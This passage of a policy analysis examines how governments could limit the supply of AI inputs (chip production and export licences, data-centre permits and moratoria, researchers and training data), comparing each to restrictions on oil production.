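Chip production currently falls well short of demand, although no government has capped production. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. CNAS attributes the shortage partly to caution among TSMC and the main memory makers, which invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI was soaring, because they had built too many factories after the pandemic. Over-expansion has bankrupted many memory companies since the 1990s, when there were more than 20 large ones.

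Chipmakers can't expand supply quickly. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and customers have already booked TSMC's capacity for its next generation of chips through 2028. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

A few private companies' investment decisions determine how fast AI compute can grow for several years. AI companies have tried to get around the supply shortage and mostly failed, which is good evidence that a limit at this point in the supply chain would work. However, the suppliers don't want to keep production low and are now investing more.

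#### The Dutch export licence

ASML needs an export licence to ship EUV machines to most countries outside the European Union. The Dutch government has used this requirement to keep the machines out of China. It could in principle refuse licences for every destination. That would be the closest equivalent in AI to refusing new drilling licences, because ASML already needs permission, no other company makes the machines, and existing ones would keep running.

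Like a drilling ban, such a refusal would work slowly, which is its main weakness. TSMC could keep using its existing machines and give more of their time to AI chips. AI companies have already expanded their supply this way, by outbidding smartphone makers for capacity in the same factories. The Netherlands would also stop the growth of its most valuable company, against the wishes of the United States and Taiwan, so it is very unlikely to try this alone.

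### China's licences for rare earths

China can put pressure on chipmaking through minerals. Chipmakers need small amounts of several rare earths, a group of 17 metals. For example, lithography machines use rare-earth magnets to position the wafer precisely, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching equipment. China mines well over half of the world's rare earths and refines around 90%.

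In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced that foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced processors or memory, or the equipment that produces them. The following month China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States, but it kept the April licence requirement.

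The Chinese government's control over minerals extends to AI chips. The state owns the country's minerals and sets quotas for mining and refining rare earths. Its leverage comes mainly from refining rather than from owning the deposits. Many other countries have deposits, but some have sent their ore to China because they lacked refineries. Other countries could rebuild the refining industry with enough time and money.

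If China refused export licences for rare earths, equipment makers would be hurt first. Machines already in TSMC's factories would keep running until they needed replacement parts, and companies can stockpile rare earths because they need only small amounts. China has also used these licences as a bargaining tool in trade disputes, and there is no sign that it wants fewer AI chips in the world.

### How American export licences reach foreign chips

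Export licensing is the strongest power that any government currently uses over AI chips. The United States can require a license for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a buyer in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American export regulations can apply to a chip made abroad if the manufacturer uses certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment comes from such technology. Every leading chip factory depends on equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and chip designers rely on American software, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips.

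The United States can't police factories in Taiwan, but it can fine companies that break the rule and cut them off from American suppliers, which TSMC would struggle to operate without. When the United States extended the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, has expanded its controls on AI chips since October 2022. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November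 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies could get round the earlier controls by renting chips abroad. A company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could pay a data centre in Malaysia to train its model on them, and no chip had to enter China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets this arrangement. It requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Officials decide each application individually.

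The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Anthropic used more than 1,500 times the threshold at the end of 2025. Linked data centres that operate as a single system count together, as Morrison Foerster explains, so a company can't avoid the rule simply by spreading its chips over several buildings.

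The rule also applies after a sale. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". These continuing conditions resemble those in a Norwegian production licence, although the United States owns neither the chips nor the buildings. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

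The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The data centre requirement instead exempts the commercial recommender systems that shops and social media companies use.

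#### The reported effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but a person familiar with its plans said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

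People close to the companies made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage. But Moonshot was short of compute before the rule. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not keep up with demand.

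Chips are only part of the reason for Z.AI's delay. American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. One source said these defences had partly held up GLM-5.5, planned for November. Z.AI instead released a smaller model, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets the smaller model match those with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the design makes up for some of the computing power Z.AI lacks.

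#### Smuggling

Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, so the total is very uncertain.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

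Officials could catch hot oil from Texas at pipelines and ports, but AI chips pass through no such bottleneck once they leave the factory. CNAS recommends location verification, in which a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

Smuggling is a smaller problem for a limit on production than for a limit on exports to one country. Smuggled chips come from the same few factories as legal ones, so if TSMC made fewer chips, there would be fewer to smuggle. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and smugglers could not have added to that total.

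### What export licences leave alone

American export controls cover sales to foreign countries and transfers within or between them. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft for a data centre in the United States, the sale needs no export licence. The government therefore can't use export controls to limit American AI developers at home, where they can buy as many chips as they can find and afford.

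The controls don't reduce the number of chips in the world as long as chip factories are running at full capacity. In March 2026, uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Nvidia then moved some of its production capacity at TSMC to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered, CNAS reports. The new rule on data centres may have a similar effect, since data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

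CNAS sees it as a benefit when chips withheld from China go to other buyers, and argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. American chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so redirecting supply to American companies counts as success. A climate campaigner, by contrast, would be dismayed if oil that one country refused to sell went to another buyer.

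To turn export licensing into a limit on supply, the United States would need a new law covering domestic sales, or an agreement with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to restrict production. The foreign direct product rule shows that the United States could probably enforce such an agreement against companies abroad.

### What would happen if chip production stopped

If governments agreed to stop all production of new AI chips, existing chips would gradually wear out, but developers would also learn to reach the same level of capability with less compute. Researchers call this an increase in algorithmic efficiency.

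Multiplying the number of chips by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If a share r of the chips retires each year and efficiency rises by a share g, then effective compute after t years is:

E(t) = E0 × [(1 − r)(1 + g)]^t

If 20% of chips are retired each year, for example, 80 out of 100 are left after one year. Efficiency gains of 25% a year would exactly offset this loss, because the remaining 80 chips would do the work of 100 original ones (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Effective compute would shrink if the gains were slower and grow despite the halt if they were faster.

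| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after one year | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 33 |
| 10% | 88 | 53 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 68% | 135 | 440 |
| 183% | 226 | 5,900 |

All the rows start from 100. Fuel economy has a similar effect on oil, but cars do not become 25% more efficient every year.

#### How fast efficiency has been improving

Published estimates of the annual gain in training efficiency are all well above 25%. Hernandez and Brown calculated in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012, a gain of 68% a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models had halved about every eight months, a gain of 183% a year. Their uncertainty range of five to 14 months implies gains of about 80% to 430%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive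 of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving fourfold a year, a gain of 300%.

These estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025. Earlier work implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested the main innovations on small models and added findings from other studies, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods that save more compute as models get larger, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

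Developers would gain much less from these methods if they could no longer build larger systems. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is 52% a year, so gains that don't depend on scale were smaller than that. Those gains would have had to total about 12-fold over the same period to offset a 20% annual loss of chips. The evidence from small models is therefore consistent with effective compute either rising or falling after a halt, whereas the headline estimates imply that it would rise fast.

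#### Research without new chips

Developers also need chips to find better methods, because they test ideas by training models. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments rather than for the final training of its models, according to Epoch AI. As chips went out of service, researchers would run fewer large experiments and might miss methods that work only at scale.

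They would have ways to adapt. More efficient methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so it could nearly double its research compute by no longer serving customers, or raise it by about half by halving the compute it uses to serve them. The first option would eliminate its revenue, but the second might be bearable if prices rose. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017 without an unusual amount of compute, although its full benefits appeared only in much larger models.

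A halt would probably slow the growth of effective compute greatly but not reverse it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. With efficiency gains of 183%, this would raise effective compute about 8.5-fold in a year. If a halt cut the efficiency gain to 68%, effective compute would still grow by about 35% a year. It would shrink only if the gain fell below 25%, which would require a much sharper slowdown in research.

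#### Why the existing chips would last longer

The 20% retirement rate may be too high for a world without new chips, since scarcity makes old ones worth keeping. CNAS reports that the H100, which came into wide use in 2023, costs more to rent today than it did several years ago. Meta has already decided to run some of its older data centres for longer because it can't get enough new servers. If only 10% of chips retired each year, efficiency gains of 11% a year would offset the loss.

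The stock of chips in use would also keep growing for a few months after production stopped. At the end of 2025, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were probably not yet in service. If production had stopped then, operators could still have increased their running compute by up to a quarter.

Frontier developers could expand for even longer by taking chips from other users. The five largest used about 38% of operating compute, so they could have more than doubled their capacity without any new chips if they had outbid everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic are already growing faster than the overall industry. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI in particular would therefore need to limit how developers use chips, as well as how many chips factories make.

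## Data centre permits, land and electricity

AI chips need a building with enough electricity, and companies need official permission to build one. Data centres are therefore the AI input that most resembles an oil field. In 2026 several American governors used existing powers to stop issuing some of these permits. Local bans are far more numerous but had delayed only a few projects by October. Governors elected in November could delay many more, because companies have not started building most of the data centres due to open in 2028.

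### The permissions a data centre needs

A Norwegian oil company deals mainly with one ministry, whereas an American data centre developer needs permission from several authorities, none of which controls the whole project.

| Permission | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Whether a data centre may stand on the site, and on what terms | City or county |
| Air permit | Pollution from gas turbines and backup generators | State or district agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
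| Stormwater permit | Run-off from a construction site of an acre or more | State agency, or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Grid connection | Whether and when the site can draw power | Utility and grid operator, under state and federal regulators |
| Public land | Whether the project may use government land | The government that owns the land |

Local governments usually act first, by changing their zoning rules. AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use* describes amendments to the municipal code as a key way to restrict data centres. Some of these amendments amount to a ban, while others set limits on noise, water use or distance from neighbours that a developer can meet by adjusting the project's design.

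State agencies issue many environmental permits under authority delegated by the federal government. State requirements may affect more of a data centre's energy infrastructure than federal approvals do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Ungovr's *United States*, an online legal guide, finds no federal permitting statute specific to data centres.

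A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own power plant, but it then depends more on getting an air permit. Amazon is backing a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, that would power one campus off the grid. The plant's permits allow it to generate up to 7.65 gigawatts (GW) and emit up to 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

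Public land is the only item in the table that a government can refuse as its owner, as Norway can refuse to license a block of seabed. For the other items, officials apply rules about pollution, noise or the grid. An air permit depends on the generators' emissions, so an agency would struggle to justify refusing one because of what the chips will compute. Governors have mostly avoided this problem by pausing permits while officials study the industry, rather than refusing them permanently.

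### Pauses in New York, Oregon and Maine

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on permits for large data centres. It stops the state's environmental regulator from issuing discretionary permits to any data centre that can use 50 MW or more until another department finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

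The 50 MW threshold in New York's data centre moratorium is low enough to cover any site built to train frontier models. The first phase of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had 147 MW. But the order exempts existing facilities and projects whose permit applications the regulator had already accepted as complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Nearly 12 GW of data centre projects were waiting for a grid connection in the state in May, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. More than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

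Oregon first acted as a landowner, barring projects involving state land, and Governor Tina Kotek then asked the environmental regulator to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). The pause has covered air and water-discharge permits since 9 October and runs until 1 July 2027.

Maine nearly acted before either of them. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new facilities above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April after lawmakers declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The state did end tax incentives for data centres. The pause would have affected less than 5 MW of capacity, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's summary of research by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centre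 construction.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured restrictions or opposed development in 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in Mesa (2026), *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 restrictive measures that had passed or were on track to pass, at least 17 of which ban large data centres outright.

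The elections for governor matter more because a governor can affect permits across a whole state. The winners in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause construction, and those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. About 40% of planned American data centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors made such promises, according to Stock and Thornton's *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (2026).

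This 40% covers projects that companies hope to build in those states, some of which already have permits. The bank UBS estimated more narrowly that a pause could affect about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028 (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*).

### Texas before and after the vote

Texas is the largest American market for data centres, and its governor, Greg Abbott, had long tried to attract them. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centres from sales tax for 20 years. He changed his position as rural opposition grew in the summer of 2026.

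In August he asked ERCOT, the grid operator, and the state's electricity regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and paused approvals to power up large new ones. On 21 September he ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and stormwater permits, to stop issuing them to data centres until the reviews were complete. The order also held up developers who planned to avoid the grid by generating their own power.

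The agency did not fully carry out the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions for data centres in the following weeks. Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system that nobody had switched off. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and made applicants file on paper.

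Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting was over. His office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by 16 November the agency was processing permits again. ERCOT does not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. One of the first approvals was for a gas plant of about 750 MW at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data centre in the Rio Grande Valley.

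Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs the environmental agency. However, she can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the state Senate must confirm them. The regular legislative session ends on 31 May, and new laws would generally take effect on 1 September. Her moratorium could last four to seven months if she ties it to that timetable, or less if she calls a special session or reaches a deal with developers.

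Developers have about nine weeks between the end of Abbott's pause and the start of Hinojosa's term. Any permit they obtain in that time should survive a moratorium that covers only new permits. Oil companies in Denmark and New Zealand similarly kept the licences they already held when their governments stopped issuing more. A government that announces in advance that it will refuse permits gives companies a reason to apply early, and in Texas the outgoing governor is still granting them.

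### The federal government's position

The Trump administration wants more data centres and has tried to speed up the approvals it controls. An executive order aims to simplify federal environmental reviews, offers federal land for data centres and provides loan guarantees, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*. The order does not override state environmental laws, according to Compute Law Blog. A project on federal land may still need state air and water permits.

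The EPA has made air permits less effective at stopping construction. Its September 2025 guidance lets developers begin some building work unrelated to emissions before they have the permit, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*. A developer can therefore put up part of a data centre while waiting for permission to run the generators.

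Trump has also threatened to restrict federal funding for states whose AI laws his administration finds burdensome, Construction Dive reports, though a pause on air permits may not count as an AI law. Congress could go further. In September, the Congressional Research Service set out which constitutional powers Congress might use to regulate data centres, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. Until Congress acts, states and counties can stop a project that the president supports.

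### How much the bans have delayed

After checking project by project, SemiAnalysis judged in October that local moratoria would probably delay three projects with about 2.3 GW of capacity, out of about 21 GW planned in the areas the moratoria covered, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in 2027.

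The audit found that most bans did not affect "the site, the permit, or the timeline". Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes many places that adopted a moratorium before anyone had proposed a data centre there, so that officials could write rules first. Such a ban may discourage later projects, but it does not delay any that are already planned.

Other projects already had the approval that a moratorium withheld, or were legally protected from the change. Many of the rest didn't need a permit until after the moratorium ended. For example, if a county stops issuing permits for six months, a developer who won't need one for a year isn't delayed. According to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), protections and timing explain why most of the unaffected capacity escaped.

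A different count suggests much more disruption. Data Center Watch, a research firm, found that at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

Both findings can be true if many of the 75 projects were unlikely to open soon anyway. Developers often propose more sites than they will build. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 311 GW of the more than 410 GW of connection requests in Texas will never become working capacity. Data Center Watch itself warned in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because projects also stall over problems with utilities, finance and demand.

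SemiAnalysis's figures are better evidence of how much the bans have reduced computing capacity, because they concern projects likely to be built. They are still forecasts, and the firm sells them to investors. Some delays are serious. An Oracle project in New Mexico, for example, slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of problems with approvals and compliance.

#### Why 2028 could be different

The October audit left out the Texas permit freeze and came before the elections. It therefore measures the effects of scattered local bans and provides little evidence about a statewide freeze in a large market.

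Timing will again protect the 2027 projects, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in SemiAnalysis's top 20 states is already under construction. SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, but developers have not started building most of it. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 additions, so Barkin and colleagues considered a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast.

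Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated that candidates promising a pause could win in states with roughly 30 GW of 2028 capacity. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the figure would fall to 5.7 GW. How much capacity opens late will depend on which permits each project still needs and how long each pause lasts, so neither number is a forecast of delayed capacity.

### A freeze stops new buildings, but existing ones keep running

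If governments approved no new data centres, the computing capacity of existing ones would not decline as an oil field's output does. It could grow, because owners can replace old chips with newer ones that do more calculations with the same electricity.

A permit freeze therefore limits growth in the electricity available to AI, and compute only indirectly. Its effect on developers depends on whether buildings or chips are scarcer. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses in *Datacenters 2027*, and suggest that the shortage could move from data centres to chips. If so, delaying a few buildings would have little effect on the industry, because companies would not have had enough chips to fill them and could install the chips they had at sites that opened on time.

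### Electricity prices, water and noise

State officials justify most pauses by citing data centres' effects on electricity, water and neighbours. New York's study covers these subjects, and the Texas audit included questions about power, water and tax breaks. Local governments' reasons are more mixed. Among 37 moratoria listed in Interconnect's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* in April, zoning was the most common reason, followed by general community opposition and effects on water or energy.

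Developers can often satisfy these objections by paying for grid upgrades, changing the cooling system or offering credits towards household electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who want such conditions than about those who want a pause, because conditions give a project a route to approval. Hinojosa, who told CNN after winning, "It is not that I hate data centers," also wants conditions rather than a permanent ban.

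A government that refuses an oil licence to protect the climate objects to the oil itself, so the company can't win approval by paying for a new road. Governors pause data centres because of complaints about bills and water, not to slow AI, so a state could settle every complaint and end up with more compute than before.

Opposition to data centres is persistent because it comes from neighbours who live with the drawbacks. The people who forced the Dutch government to close the Groningen gas field likewise lived with the damage. In a March Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, find that most measures against data centres so far are temporary pauses, and argue that slowing construction does not remove the demand for computing.

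### Moving to another state or country

A developer that has not started building can choose another site. Leading operators already favour places with friendlier policies, according to SemiAnalysis. About 60% of planned American capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have not promised a pause.

A developer's decision to move depends largely on how much time it would lose. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Losing typical state tax incentives, which Hinojosa also wants to end, would cost about $338 million.

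They estimate the time from project approval to running chips as follows:

| Country | Typical time |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

Suppose a project in Texas has 12 months of work left when the state delays a permit it needs by a year. If the developer waits, the chips will be running in 24 months. Starting again in the Emirates would take about 22 months, plus the time to find and prepare a site, so the developer would probably stay. If construction had not begun, waiting would take 36 months, and building in another American state would take about 24. A pause is therefore more likely to drive away new projects than half-finished ones.

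Other countries could gain if the whole United States slowed down. A one-year delay would drop it from second to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But the war with Iran has made the Gulf riskier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave returns in the Emirates about 1.7% below those in the United States. A prolonged war that delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs would leave them 7.8% below.

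The US government also has some control over whether companies move data centres abroad, because it can require an export licence for the chips. The current administration would rather keep the data centres in the United States by speeding up permits.

### Why sites with enough power are scarce

Relocating a data centre project is harder than the number of available states and countries suggests, because few sites can get hundreds of megawatts quickly. In most of the United Kingdom a grid connection can take five years or more, compared with about three in Scotland. Some developers have reportedly gone to Belgium because the German grid is congested. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power shortages and other constraints are delaying even more projects than moratoria are.

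Refusing a permit has more effect when sites with power are scarce. If Texas withholds a permit from a site that already has power, the developer may have to join a long queue for power elsewhere. Other developers that Texas has turned away will be looking for the same replacement sites. The 13 states that Barkin and colleagues examined account for 70% of the capacity due in 2028, so a few governors acting together could slow the growth of national capacity, which hundreds of counties have not done.

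A developer that builds its own power plant avoids the grid queue but usually still needs a state permit. The SpaceX plant in the Rio Grande Valley needed an air permit from the agency that Abbott had told to stop issuing them, and a new gas plant would need one in most other states too. A developer needs to find only one state that wants the investment, but that will get harder if more of the large markets close. In October a Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium in the state.

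## Researchers, data and model weights

Unlike data centres, researchers can move abroad, and anyone who holds a dataset, a published method or a model's weights can copy it at almost no cost. Governments can stop people at borders and prosecute theft, and copyright law lets authors sue. But governments mostly use these powers to keep AI capability at home or to get creators paid, and hardly ever to reduce the supply of these inputs.

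### Where AI researchers train and work

China now trains most of the world's leading AI researchers, and a growing share of them stay there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. It treats the country of each author's first degree as their country of origin.

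| Authors at NeurIPS | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The United States still gains the most from migration. Of the 2025 authors, 13% earned their first degree there, but 34% work there. The country has 30 Chinese-trained researchers for every American-trained researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

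Conference papers are an imperfect guide to frontier AI, because the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. A researcher who spent 2025 improving an unreleased model may not appear in these figures.

Most top Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States stay there. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. But even a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the AI company Moonshot.

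Chinese developers also rely less on foreign training than this story suggests. In the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked up the careers of 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Most of the 80 with American experience are now in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to have stayed.

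### Controls on researchers

A government can refuse a foreign researcher a visa. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment thinks more Chinese graduates are staying in China partly because of American visa restrictions and better jobs at home. If so, the restrictions changed where people do AI research but probably had little effect on how many do it.

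American export law also applies to conversations. If a company in California shows controlled chipmaking technology to an Iranian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Iran, and the company needs a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents. It also exempts published information, so it can't keep foreign students away from most AI research, which is free to read online.

Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States have also needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. This rule is the closest any American control comes to licensing the use of a skill. It worked quickly because the customers were a few factories that ASML already knew. It does not cover most work on AI models.

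#### China's travel restrictions

China has gone further by limiting who may leave the country. Since earlier in 2026, some leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg's sources said this was not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects.

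China's new border rules took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The rules don't require everyone to apply for permission to travel, as the lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026). They do give officials a clearer legal basis for exit bans, which China was reportedly already imposing. In March, it barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, from leaving while Meta was trying to buy the company, according to *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body. China blocked the sale in April.

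#### Legal and moral limits

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this freedom for national security, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. China has signed the covenant but has not ratified it.

Suspicion of foreign researchers can also harm innocent people. American prosecutors charged a number of Chinese researchers from 2018, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

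Even a government that ignored these objections and took away a researcher's passport would not own her skill, and it could not make her have good ideas. The value of her skill depends on her willingness to use it, a problem that does not arise with an oil deposit.

A government could reduce the number of researchers by funding fewer doctorates. This would be about as slow as refusing exploration licences, since a doctorate takes around five years and a career lasts several decades. It would also reduce research on AI safety and medicine, which relies on people with the same training.

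### Why data is not like oil

Data, unlike oil, is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Every company can train a model on the same encyclopedia, but once a refinery uses a barrel of oil, nobody else can. People have called data "the new oil" since at least 2006, and the comparison fails on this basic point. ITIF's *Data Isn't the New Oil; That Might Be a Good Thing* acknowledges the difference, though it finds other parallels strong.

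A government that wants to limit data therefore has to control every copy. How feasible this is depends on the kind of data.

**Web text** is the hardest to control, because many people already have it. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has let anyone download billions of web pages for years. Website owners can ask automated collectors to stay away, and many now do. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that owners had put more than a quarter of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used dataset off limits. But collectors can ignore these requests, which also don't affect copies made earlier.

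**Licensed collections** include newspaper archives, scientific journals and private forums. Their owners can refuse access or charge for it. In 2024 News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Thousands of private owners hold the power to refuse, as with minerals in Texas, and most would rather sell access than refuse it.

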